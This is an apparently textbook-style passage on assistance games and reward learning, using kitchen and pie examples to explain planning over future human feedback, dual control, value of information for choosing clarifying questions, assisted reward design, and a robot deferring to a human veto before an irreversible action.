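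Cooperative games with private information are usually much harder to solve than POMDPs. Each player may have seen things the other has not, so it must track what the other believes, including what the other believes about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games avoid this difficulty because they can be reduced to a POMDP with one decision-maker (Theorem 1). This POMDP has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward.

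The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Alice a rule, such as "grind the beans if you want coffee, fill the kettle if you want tea, and open the fridge if you want juice". Alice knows θ, so she can apply the rule. The coordinator then updates its belief about θ based on what she does.

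A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies in this way. The robot has no private information, so the coordinator can work out which action the robot's policy would choose and pass it on. It can reproduce Alice's policy by writing down what she would do for each value of θ. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and only θ is hidden from it.

Corollary 1 then follows from the standard result that an optimal policy in a POMDP needs only the current belief. An assistance game always has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, while Alice's action depends on both of these and on θ itself. The robot can therefore discard its record of past breakfasts once it has updated its belief.

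The corollary covers optimal pairs of policies, but the real Alice may not follow her policy in such a pair. If she stops answering after the third question of the morning, for example, the robot needs to remember how many questions it has asked as well as its belief about θ. The designer can handle this by adding the count to the state.

In a cooking example from Hadfield-Menell, a human and a robot prepare bread, meat and tomatoes for either a sandwich or a tomato soup, and only the human knows which. The state records whether they have prepared zero, one or two units of each ingredient, which makes 27 world states and 54 hidden states. Each player can prepare a unit of one ingredient or do nothing, so each has four actions.

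The coordinator has more options because its rule for the human specifies one action per recipe. With two recipes, it can choose among 4 × 4², or 64, combinations of a robot action and a rule. With ten, there would be only 270 hidden states but 4 × 4¹⁰, or about 4.2 million, combinations. The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small but makes the set of actions very large, a problem that algorithms for solving the game have to address.

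The reduction also requires both players to see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which they don't. Suppose the robot has seen that the coffee tin is empty and Alice has not. Her next action depends on what she thinks is in the tin, so the robot has to consider her beliefs about the kitchen as well as her taste in drinks. Each player has private information about the world, and Emmons and colleagues note that these games are computationally equivalent to the general two-player problem that Theorem 1 avoids.

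### When assistance becomes reward learning

Two-stage reward learning is a special case of assistance. Shah reports that it is equivalent to a two-phase communicative assistance problem. Turner and colleagues define a communicative game as one in which the human's actions do not affect how the world changes and do not depend on what she currently observes. For example, Alice can answer questions about coffee but cannot make it. In a two-phase game, all communication happens before the robot begins to act. The human's policy is also fixed, as the human model is in reward learning.

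The two problems match because the communication phase changes only the robot's belief about θ. During that phase, the robot asks questions, Alice answers, and the robot updates its belief. No more evidence about θ arrives in the acting phase, so the robot chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under a fixed belief, as the planner in two-stage reward learning does. A designer can also turn any reward-learning problem into an assistance game by treating the questions as robot actions, the answers as human actions, and the human model as the human's policy.

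Each restriction takes something away from the full game:

- A fixed human policy removes Alice's ability to adapt. She answers a question in the same way whether the robot is nearly certain that she wants coffee or has no idea.
- The communicative restriction removes her part in the work. The robot can't learn by watching her fill the kettle, and the two of them can't share the job of making breakfast.
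- The division into phases removes plans that combine acting and asking. The robot can't put out a mug now and ask about the drink later. It has to ask every question before it knows which answers it will need.

Researchers have studied games with only one of the last two restrictions. The office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has two phases but is not communicative, because the two paperclips or staples that the human makes in the learning phase count towards the total. If she makes something she doesn't want in order to inform the robot, she gives up an item she does want. In a purely communicative game, her answers would affect the total only through what the robot learns from them.

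Turner and colleagues do the reverse, using a communicative game that is not split into a communication phase and a later acting phase. The robot acts from the beginning, while the human is silent until a random moment and then reveals the whole reward function at once. Removing the separate phases cannot lower the best achievable score if the robot can ask questions at any time, because it could still ask them all before acting. This assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct and that it can find the optimal policy.

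One example is an empty restaurant that expects customers but doesn't know what they will order. The kitchen should prepare for a range of likely dishes before they arrive. A two-stage reward learner cannot do this, because it takes every order before starting any work in the kitchen.

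## Planning over feedback that has not yet arrived

Shah and colleagues make the same point as the restaurant example with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office, where it can't reach her. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and any guess has a good chance of being wrong. The steps for the crust are the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants and adds it.

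This is a single plan in which the robot does some work, learns something about θ, and then does more work based on what it learned. While it rolls out the dough, it cannot yet ask Alice its question, but it can predict that it will be able to ask later and that she will answer. A two-stage reward learner cannot represent such a plan, because it asks all its questions before it starts work.

### The planning equation

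To compare plans of this kind, the robot needs a value for every situation it could end up in. A situation consists of the visible state of the world, s, and the robot's belief, b. The robot can't see θ, but it always knows its own belief. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that treating the belief as the state turns a problem with a hidden state into an ordinary MDP.

Let V(s, b) be the expected total reward from a situation if the robot acts optimally from then on. For a human with a fixed policy, it satisfies

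$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,b,a)\, V(s',b') \Big].$$

The first sum is the immediate reward for the robot's action a, averaged over the robot's belief and over what Alice might do in the same step. The second sum covers future reward. The robot's next observation, o, consists of Alice's action and the new state s′, and b′ is the belief obtained by updating b on o with Bayes' rule. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) gives the general form of the equation for any POMDP.

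The information an action produces adds to the action's value only through V(s′, b′), and only when the robot can expect to do better with the new belief than with the old one.

The two-stage planner solves the same equation with b′ replaced by b:

$$W(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, W(s',b) \Big].$$

Since b is now a constant, the first sum is the mean reward function, and the problem is an ordinary MDP with that reward. This agrees with the theorem of Ramachandran and Amir. The equation for W is correct if no more feedback is coming, but otherwise W gives the wrong value to any action whose worth depends on what the robot will know later.

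Suppose, for example, that asking Alice a question reduces the robot's reward by one point and changes nothing in the kitchen. Under the frozen equation, asking is worth −1 + γW(s, b). Whenever W is positive, this is less than the robot could get without asking, so the planner never asks. A reward learner that asks questions therefore needs a separate rule for when to ask.

Hauskrecht notes that the belief is not a sufficient summary of the past when observations or actions take effect after a delay. For example, if the robot texts Alice and she takes an hour to reply, it has to keep track of which questions she hasn't answered yet as well as its belief, or it may send the same question again.

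### A plan as a tree

The equation becomes a tree when written out step by step. Hauskrecht describes the tree as alternating between decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the environment produces an observation. Each decision node has the belief the agent would hold after the history leading to it. To solve the tree, the agent starts at the ends of the branches and works backwards, averaging the values of the branches at each chance node and choosing the action with the highest value at each decision node.

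The frozen planner's tree can also branch, but only on physical events, such as whether the oven blows a fuse. The robot's belief is the same at every node, so its next action never depends on what Alice has said.

To fill in the branches for Alice's answers, the robot needs the human model to work out how likely each answer is and what it would mean. As in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, what an answer means depends on what Alice would have said if she had wanted something else.

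We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much the branching can add. The robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to Alice wanting apple pie, and 0.3 each to cherry and blueberry. With a plain crust, the pie scores 10 points if it is the one Alice wants and 0 otherwise. The robot can instead make a special crust that goes only with apple, and that pie scores 12 points if Alice wants apple and 0 if she doesn't. Each question loses the robot one point because it bothers Alice. The robot has no time to make a second crust. The whole job takes one afternoon, so we can ignore discounting.

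| Plan | If she wants apple | If she wants cherry | If she wants blueberry | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-only crust, apple filling | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Plain crust, apple filling | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Plain crust, cherry filling | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Plain crust, blueberry filling | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Plain crust, ask, use the filling she names | 9 | 9 | 9 | **9** |

We can work backwards from the point where the plain crust is already in the tin and Alice is home. Choosing a filling without asking is worth at most 4 points. Asking loses one point but leads to the right pie, for a total of 9. So a plain crust is worth 9 points to a robot that expects to be able to ask, and the robot makes it rather than an apple-only crust, which is worth 4.8. Asking after making the apple-only crust would only reduce its value to 3.8, because the answer could no longer change the pie.

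The frozen planner cannot use the plan in the bottom row. It values the plain crust at 4 points and the apple-only crust at 4.8, so it makes the apple-only crust. It would do the same if the special crust improved an apple pie by a hundredth of a point instead of two, because it assigns no value to the fact that the plain crust suits three fillings.

The plain crust remains the better choice under much less favourable assumptions. If Alice has to work late, the robot must fill the plain crust with apple without knowing whether she wants it. If the probability that she gets home in time is h, the plain crust is worth 9h + 4(1 − h). That exceeds 4.8 when h is above 0.16, so a one in five chance of hearing from her is enough. If she is certain to be home, the plain crust is better as long as asking her reduces the score by less than 5.2 points.

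Planning over future feedback doesn't always favour waiting, however. With the original costs, if the robot is more than 75% sure that Alice wants apple, the apple-only crust is worth more than 9 points, so the robot should make that crust without asking her.

A planner can also go wrong by assuming it will learn more than it will. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step. A QMDP robot would correctly make the plain crust. But once Alice was home, it would value waiting a moment at 10 points and asking at 9, because it expects to know her preference in a moment either way. So it would keep waiting until dinner, when it would have to guess. Hauskrecht notes that such planners gather information in some problems but never in others.

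### Why free information cannot hurt on average

Each row of the table shows what one plan earns for each value of θ. The expected value of the plan is the sum of those numbers weighted by the belief, so it changes along a straight line as probability shifts from one value of θ to another. This is as true of the plan with a question in it as of the others. The robot picks whichever plan is best at its current belief. With α(θ) for the entries in a plan's row,

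$$V(b) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \alpha(\theta).$$

V is the maximum of a set of straight lines, so it is convex in b, meaning that its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. Hauskrecht gives the general result, originally due to Sondik, for planning over any finite number of steps.

Convexity implies that free information never lowers the robot's expected reward. Suppose the robot will make an observation o before it has to choose, and let $b_o$ be its belief afterwards. The robot can't predict which way its belief will move on average, because if it could, it should have moved already. So the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value of the average:

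$$\sum_o P(o)\, V(b_o) \;\ge\; V\Big(\sum_o P(o)\, b_o\Big) = V(b).$$

This also makes sense intuitively. A robot that has been told something can always carry on with its earlier plan, so the new information can only add to its choices.

The robot with the plain crust in its tin has three fillings to choose from. Without further information, it makes apple, for an expected 4 points. Alice's shopping list would show whether she wants apple but wouldn't distinguish cherry from blueberry. If the robot finds the list, it has a 0.4 probability of learning that she wants apple and earning 10 points. With probability 0.6, it has to guess between two equally likely fillings, for an expected 5 points. Its overall expected score is 7. Hearing the full answer without losing any points would raise that to 10.

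Some information does not raise the expected score. If a faint clue would move the probability of apple to either 0.5 or 0.35, with the rest split evenly between the other two, apple would remain the best guess in both cases and the expected score would still be 4. A clue can also leave the robot less sure than before, and V then falls. The guarantee applies only to the average over everything the robot might have observed.

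The guarantee also depends on the human model, because the robot uses that model to compute both the probabilities of the observations and its new beliefs. Suppose the robot believes that people leave out the fruit they want in a pie, but Alice leaves out the fruit she wants to keep for breakfast and never wants that fruit in the pie. The robot loses no points by looking at the counter, and it expects looking to raise its score from 4 points to 10. But its score drops to zero, because it now picks a wrong filling every time.

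### Why taking turns is not enough

Shah and colleagues argue that interleaved reward learning, which lets the frozen planner go back to learning from time to time, doesn't solve the planner's problem. They included it in their comparison because people often suggested it as a solution.

Suppose the robot alternates between the two stages every hour, starting at noon. In the learning stage it has nobody to ask, so its belief stays at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In the acting stage it solves the frozen equation and makes the apple-only crust. Alice comes home at six, and in the next learning stage the robot asks what she wants. Her answer makes it certain of θ. In 60% of cases she wants cherry or blueberry, and the robot can't use the crust for either.

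The interleaved robot's expected score is 4.8 points minus one for the question, or 3.8. It would have done better never to ask. A robot that plans over the answer scores 9, even though it has the same starting belief and human model and asks Alice the same question at the same time. The scores differ only because the two planners valued the plain crust differently at noon.

Switching between the stages more often would not help, because no learning stage before six would reach Alice. Passing the planner the full belief instead of a point estimate would not help either, because the apple-only crust also scores highest under the mean reward function.

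Hauskrecht illustrates POMDPs with a doctor treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The doctor can wait, order tests or operate. The disease may get worse during the wait, and the wrong treatment may rule out the right one later. An interleaved learner could operate based on the most likely diagnosis before the test results arrived. It would interpret the results correctly and update its belief when they arrived.

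Adding a rule against closing off options would not fix the interleaved robot, because nearly every action closes off something. Even making the plain crust rules out the 12-point apple pie, and doing nothing until six may rule out dinner. To tell which options are worth keeping, the robot has to consider which answers it is likely to get and what it would do after each, which is what the planning equation calculates.

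### When the simpler methods do as well

If all the feedback comes before the robot has to act, the methods do equally well. Suppose Alice answers her phone at noon. The robot loses one point but learns θ before it touches the dough. It makes the apple-only crust if she wants apple and the plain crust otherwise, which earns 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 9.8 points. The robot's belief does stay the same from then on, so V and W are equal, and there is no reason to use the more complicated planner.

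They also tie if no early action limits later ones and the robot gets the same answers whatever it does. Suppose there is enough flour and time for a second crust. The interleaved robot makes an apple-only crust in the afternoon, asks at six, and in 60% of cases throws the crust away and starts again. If it loses no points for the wasted flour, it also earns 9.8 points, and planning ahead could not improve on that.

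This may help explain why interleaving worked so well in Christiano and colleagues' experiments with games and simulated robots. An agent that plays a bad game of Pong can start a new one, so its actions before the next batch of comparisons rule out very few later options. A robot in a real kitchen has fewer chances to start again, and it may break something irreplaceable, such as a vase that belonged to Alice's grandmother.

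### Dual control

Engineers studied this problem long before anyone applied it to human preferences. In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of dual control for systems whose properties are partly unknown at the start. The control is "dual" because an action can both steer the system and reveal how it works. Sometimes these aims conflict, and the best action may steer badly now but make later steering more accurate. Feldbaum called this probing. He showed that dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its end, gives the optimal policy in principle, though the calculation is often impractical.

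Reward learning methods have close counterparts in control theory. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares several controllers for a simple system whose response to the controls is uncertain. A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if its current estimate of the unknown quantity were correct. A "cautious" controller accounts for the uncertainty in its estimate when choosing an action, but it doesn't choose actions in order to reduce that uncertainty. A dual controller also considers how the action will improve its later estimates. An interleaved reward learner resembles the certainty-equivalent controller if it acts on a point estimate and the cautious one if it acts on its full belief.

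Certainty equivalence can nonetheless be the best possible policy. This happens in the classical linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, in which the system responds linearly to the controls, the cost is quadratic and the noise follows a normal distribution. A bedroom thermostat shows the role of the quadratic cost. Let θ be the temperature Alice prefers, and suppose she loses $(t - \theta)^2$ points each night if the robot sets the room to t degrees. If the robot's belief has mean m and variance v, the expected loss is

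$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t - \theta)^2\big] = (t - m)^2 + v.$$

The best setting for tonight is m, however large v is. Tomorrow's expected loss depends on how much the robot has learned by then. If Alice says the same things at breakfast whatever the setting was, the robot can't reduce tomorrow's loss by choosing a different setting tonight. It should therefore set the thermostat to m, update its belief in the morning and repeat, as an interleaved learner would.

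Now suppose that θ is either 18 or 22 degrees, with equal probability, and that Alice mentions the temperature only when it is at least four degrees off. The interleaved robot sets the room to 20. Alice loses 4 points and says nothing. The robot takes her silence into account, but she would have been silent for either value of θ, so its belief doesn't change. It chooses 20 again every night, and after ten nights Alice has lost 40 points.

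A robot that plans over her reactions sets the room to 18 on the first night. She loses either 0 or 16 points that night, an average of 8. Her reaction in the morning reveals θ, because she complains if she prefers 22 and says nothing if she prefers 18, so she loses nothing on later nights. The test adds an average of 4 points to her loss on the first night, and the later savings have made up for this by the third.

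The interleaved robot's shortfall in this example grows with every night it runs. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certainty-equivalent controller's shortfall also grows over time in a class of linear-quadratic systems where small actions produce weak observations. When the controller's estimate of the state is close to zero, so is its action. The next observation is then mostly noise, so the controller learns little and its estimate tends to stay small.

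They compared the certainty-equivalent controller with an open-loop one, which fixes all its actions in advance, and with the optimal policy. The results depend on a quantity q, which measures how strongly the information from a certainty-equivalent action affects the next estimate. When q is low enough, even the optimal policy beats the fixed plan by no more than a constant amount, however long the system runs. When q is high enough, certainty equivalence beats the fixed plan by a margin that grows in proportion to the running time.

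In a range between these extremes, certainty equivalence gains at most a constant amount over the fixed plan, while a policy that occasionally probes gains an amount proportional to the running time. A controller in this range can update its estimate after every observation and still gain almost nothing from feedback, so frequent updating doesn't guarantee a small loss. These theorems cover systems with a single state variable, and they don't establish how often real assistants are in the same position.

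A controller's actions have a dual effect when they influence the accuracy of its later estimates. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem held that, for the broader linear-quadratic problem, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in one half of the proof and a counterexample in which actions affect the accuracy of the estimates but certainty equivalence is still optimal. Within this class of problems, a dual effect is therefore necessary for certainty equivalence to fail, but not sufficient.

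The pie problem falls outside that class, and certainty equivalence can fail there even without a dual effect. Suppose Alice announces which pie she wants as she walks through the door, whatever the robot has been doing, so the robot's actions do not affect what it learns. An interleaved learner still makes the apple-only crust and averages 4.8 points, while a robot that plans over the announcement makes the plain crust and gets 10. Unlike a thermostat setting, which the robot can change the next night, an apple-only crust cannot be changed to suit a cherry pie. Planning over future feedback can therefore help in two ways, by producing information that would not otherwise arrive and by leaving the robot able to use information that will arrive anyway.

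Dual control is hard to compute even in very small problems. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) studies a model with a single unknown number and no changing state, and finds that the equations don't generally have a closed-form solution. In a POMDP, the tree of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions and three possible answers at each step, it has about 250,000 paths after five steps.

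One compromise is to plan over learning only for the near future. Arcari, Hewing and Schlichting, in *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty*, divide the planning horizon into two parts. In the early part, their controller builds a tree of scenarios and accounts for what it would learn in each. In the later part, it holds the knowledge on each branch fixed and chooses a sequence of actions for the remaining steps. In the pie example, branching on Alice's one answer and holding the belief fixed after that would be enough to find the plan worth 9 points.

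## Choosing which questions to ask and when

The robot in the pie example had only one question to consider. A household robot could ask Alice thousands, and each would take some of her time, so the robot needs a way to score questions before asking them.

### Two ways to score a question

One criterion is information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about θ. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

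$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta),$$

which is zero when the robot is certain and 3 bits when it spreads its belief evenly over eight possibilities. Three bits is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one possibility in eight. The information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer o:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_o P(o \mid q)\, H(b_o).$$

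The other criterion is value of information, the expected value of the best action after the answer minus the expected value of the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the formula

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_o P(o \mid q)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_o}[U(\theta, a)] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}[U(\theta, a)],$$

where U(θ, a) is the reward for action a if the person's parameter is θ. Their agent subtracts the cost of asking, picks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive one.

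The two criteria can rank questions differently because an answer may reveal a lot about a person without changing what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller when she has to arrive can settle the choice, while asking which airlines she likes cannot help with it, even though the answer may reveal a good deal about her.

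Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that the criteria agree when the robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its belief gives to the true θ. The value of its current belief is then −H(b), so the value of a question is exactly its information gain. Information gain is therefore the right criterion for a system whose only job is to know θ. The learning stage of a two-stage reward learner is roughly such a system, because its only output is a belief. Some current systems use this criterion directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards an agent's question by how much the answer raises the log-probability of the user's true goal.

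### Questions that may never matter

Shah illustrates this problem with the example of a household robot that has just been switched on and starts learning θ. It asks when its owner likes to have dinner. Later it asks what colour she would paint the house if she ever wanted to, and where she would prefer to hide if aliens landed from Mars. All three answers are evidence about her reward function. A person would skip the last two questions because the situations probably won't arise, but the reward-learning module can't filter them out this way because it doesn't have access to the planner's predictions about which situations will arise. A robot that learns and plans in one system can ask only questions that are relevant to its likely plans. Shah and colleagues call this relevance-aware active learning and list it as a separate benefit of assistance.

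We can use invented numbers to compare the house-paint question with the question about the pie filling. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer any of eight colours, and painting the house in the right one is worth 20 points while any other is worth nothing. A robot that has to guess expects 2.5 points, so knowing the colour is worth 17.5 points if the house gets painted, which has a 1% chance of happening. We take the filling question from the last section, at the moment when the plain crust is in the tin and Alice is home.

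| | Which filling? | Which house colour? |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1.57 bits | **3 bits** |
| Value of information | **10 − 4 = 6 points** | 0.01 × 17.5 = 0.175 points |
| Cost of asking | 1 point | 1 point |
| Net value of asking now | **5 points** | −0.825 points |

A robot that maximises information gain asks about the paint first, whereas one that maximises value of information asks about the filling and not about the paint.

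The robot can wait and ask Alice only if she decides to have the house painted, when the answer is worth 17.5 points and the deduction for asking is still one point. Today, this plan has an expected value of 0.01 × (17.5 − 1), or 0.165 points, which is better than asking now or never asking. The robot avoids the deduction in the 99% of cases where nobody needs the answer.

The value of deferring a question depends on whether the robot will be able to ask it later. Suppose the robot has only an even chance of reaching Alice once the painters are at the door. If the probability of painting is p, asking in advance is worth 17.5p − 1 and deferring is worth half of 16.5p, so asking in advance is better once p is above about 11%. At 1% the robot should still wait. If Alice is certain to be reachable, and waiting does no other harm, asking in advance is never better.

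### How long a question can wait

Waiting does harm when the robot has to start work in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They gave language-model agents 84 task variants whose instructions lacked a piece of information, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. Their score is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

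On a set of tool-use tasks, agents scored 0.40 if they never learned the missing part of the goal and 0.80 if they had it from the start. Agents that received it after 10% of the steps scored 0.78, but those that received it after 30% scored only 0.50, and by 70% it made no difference. Missing details about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly. Agents scored 0.46 when they received these details after 10% of the steps and 0.36 when they received them halfway through, against 0.33 without them. Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the earlier work depends on the missing information. An agent that has misunderstood the goal may have to discard everything, while one that lacks a file name has probably done some useful work.

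According to their abstract, any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no clarification at all, but the detailed results are milder. In code-repair tasks with a missing constraint, agents that learned it after 90% of the steps scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never did. The samples are also small, with 5 to 28 model-task pairs for each kind of information in the tool-use tests.

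These agents had no way to ask questions. The user sent the information unprompted, so the agents, like the interleaved robot that made an apple-only crust at noon, had no particular reason to keep their options open for it. An agent that expected the answer could have started with steps that suit every likely goal, and a late answer might then have lost its value more slowly. The results therefore show that deferring a question can make the answer much less useful to agents that don't plan for it, but they are weaker evidence about agents that do.

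### A reward learner that knows its tasks

A defender of reward learning can reply that an active reward learner doesn't have to ask about Martians. Given a list of upcoming tasks and their probabilities, it can rank its questions by value of information instead of information gain. It would then put the filling question first and drop the paint question, as the assistance-game robot does. This is a good reply, and recent experiments support it.

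Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that keeps a belief about what the user wants, simulates her possible answers to each candidate question, and estimates how much better it could then act. They formulate the problem as an assistance game, but in a simulated kitchen REVOIR asks all its questions after hearing the task ("prepare an omelet for breakfast") and before committing to a physical plan, as a reward learner that knows its task would.

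Given a few example users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44%, although it asked roughly five times as many questions and could spread them through the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that REVOIR outperformed an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the systems also differed in how they kept track of preferences.

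A second test, on ambiguous factual queries, does isolate the effect of scoring questions by their value. The researchers compared REVOIR with a variant that differed only in choosing questions to maximise information gain. With a small language model and about two questions per query, REVOIR scored 0.537 for the correctness of its final answers and the variant scored 0.526, compared with 0.495 for answering without asking any questions. REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after 5.6 questions, while the variant asked up to nine and never reached 0.54. With a stronger model, the variant's answers were slightly more correct, but it asked noticeably more questions. This suggests that scoring questions by their value mainly reduces the number the user has to answer.

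Huang and colleagues compared the two criteria by using each to choose which questions an agent practised asking during training. Value of information gave higher average scores than information gain in all six test settings. In two of the six, information gain scored lower than no guidance, by 3.3 and 2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task itself. Both studies relied on simulated users.

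Calculating the value of information requires a reward for every combination of θ and action as well as a belief, whereas information gain requires only the belief. If those reward estimates are wrong, the scores will be too. Dong and colleagues tested their agent on a guessing game in which a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10, with a penalty for each question. At the three lowest penalties, it beat the best of the rival methods, which they had tuned separately for each penalty, by between 0.34 and 1.36 points. At the two highest, it lost by about 0.9. The best policy at the highest penalty was never to ask, which scored 0, while their agent scored −0.96. Under their rule, an agent asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty, so one with accurate beliefs could not do worse on average than never asking. Their agent must therefore have been overestimating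 the value of its questions.

The usual one-step version of the formula also scores each question as if it were the last, which can make it undervalue questions. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want any of four pies, worth 10 points if right and nothing if wrong, and that a custard tart is worth 6 points whatever she wants. One yes-or-no question narrows the pies to two. The best guess is then worth 5 points, so the robot would still make the tart, and the question has no value on its own. Two questions identify the pie and leave 8 points after the 2-point deduction for asking them. A robot using the one-step formula never asks the first question, even though it has an information gain of one bit. The planning equation from the last section handles this correctly because it includes the option of asking again in the value of the situation after the first answer.

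A reward learner could also look several questions ahead, but it has to finish asking before it acts, so it still cannot plan to ask a question partway through its actions. Suppose Alice's house has a hundred possible jobs like the painting, each with a 1% chance of coming up, and Alice's preference about each is unknown. A learner that ranks the questions by value will correctly ask none of them in advance, so it has to guess when a job comes up. A robot that waits to ask about each job until it comes up gains an average of 0.165 points per possible job, or 16.5 points in total, and interrupts Alice about once.

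Relaxing the schedule further, so that the learner can reopen its questions whenever a new job arrives, recovers the 16.5 points. It doesn't solve the pie problem, because the right crust at noon depends on whether an answer is coming at six. To choose the right crust, the planner has to know what the learner will ask, and the learner has to know what the planner will do, so the two stages are no longer separate.

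REVOIR has a limited form of this ability. In one version of the factual test, the user could correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR included the likely correction in the value of answering straight away. With the small model, it asked fewer questions than before and needed fewer clarifications in total, including corrections, while the other methods needed more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that REVOIR cannot yet fully interleave questions with the intermediate steps of a physical task.

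### Bringing the designer's corrections forward

Sometimes the robot should prompt a correction instead of waiting for it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) starts from how engineers develop a reward function for a self-driving car. They write one that works in a few traffic scenes, eventually find a scene where it leads to bad driving, revise it, and repeat the process. This may continue after the car is on the road, where the next bad scene could be a crash. The paper's system anticipates these revisions and looks for the scenes most likely to prompt useful ones while the car is still in simulation.

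It builds on an idea from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, that a written reward function is only evidence about what the designer wants, and that the robot should interpret it in the context in which she wrote it. If she has looked at scenes $M_1$ to $M_n$, the probability that she writes the reward $\tilde\theta$ when her true parameter is θ is proportional to

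$$\exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_\theta(\xi_i)\Big),$$

where $\xi_i$ is the path the car takes in scene $M_i$ if it optimises $\tilde\theta$, and β measures her skill. She is likely to write something that produces good driving in the scenes she has seen. A scene she has not seen doesn't appear in the formula, so the system stays uncertain about any part of θ that matters only there.

In each round, the system updates its belief about θ, samples candidate scenes, and calculates how much it expects to learn from the designer's revised reward for each scene. It then shows her the most informative one, and she writes a reward that works there.

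He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car merging into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, control effort and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, the method reached a better reward than showing them random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some of the scenes it chose looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

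They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. These rewards led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, in held-out scenes when the system had chosen the scenes the experts worked with. In several of the scenes that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car broke none of the test rules but narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for rule violations would not have found those scenes. The study was small, and the method can find only failures that occur somewhere in its set of simulated scenes.

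He and Dragan describe their work as active reward learning, and the car is not deployed until the designer has finished revising. They aim for high reward after deployment, which is a form of value of information. They found this impossible to optimise directly because the scenes the car will meet are unknown, so the system maximises information gain one round ahead. They justify this by arguing that a car with the exact θ would drive well everywhere. Four rounds of revision won't determine θ exactly, so the choice between information gain and reward after deployment matters again. The system would still show the designer a scene that reveals a great deal about θ but never occurs on a real road, which is another version of the house-paint question.

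## Why the agent is cautious and still useful

A robot can use the same calculation to decide when to ask a question and when to let a person stop it. Suppose a box of old papers has stood in Alice's hall for a month, and the robot could put it out for the recycling lorry. Nobody can get the papers back once the lorry has taken them. The robot can put the box out, leave it, or tell Alice its plan and let her say no.

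### A veto over an irreversible action

Let U be the value to Alice of putting the box out, with leaving it counted as zero. The robot doesn't know U. If it acts now, it expects E[U]. If it defers to Alice, and she knows U and chooses well, she allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. The result is then max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least zero, so

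$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do on its own. If the person makes no mistakes and deferring to them carries no penalty, then deferring is never worse on average than acting alone.

Suppose the box is clutter with probability 0.8 and contains something Alice needs with probability 0.2. Throwing it away has a utility U of +10 in the first case and −30 in the second, so acting without asking is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points on average. Deferring to Alice is worth 8, because her veto removes the expected loss of 6. A robot that expected no answer would throw the box away.

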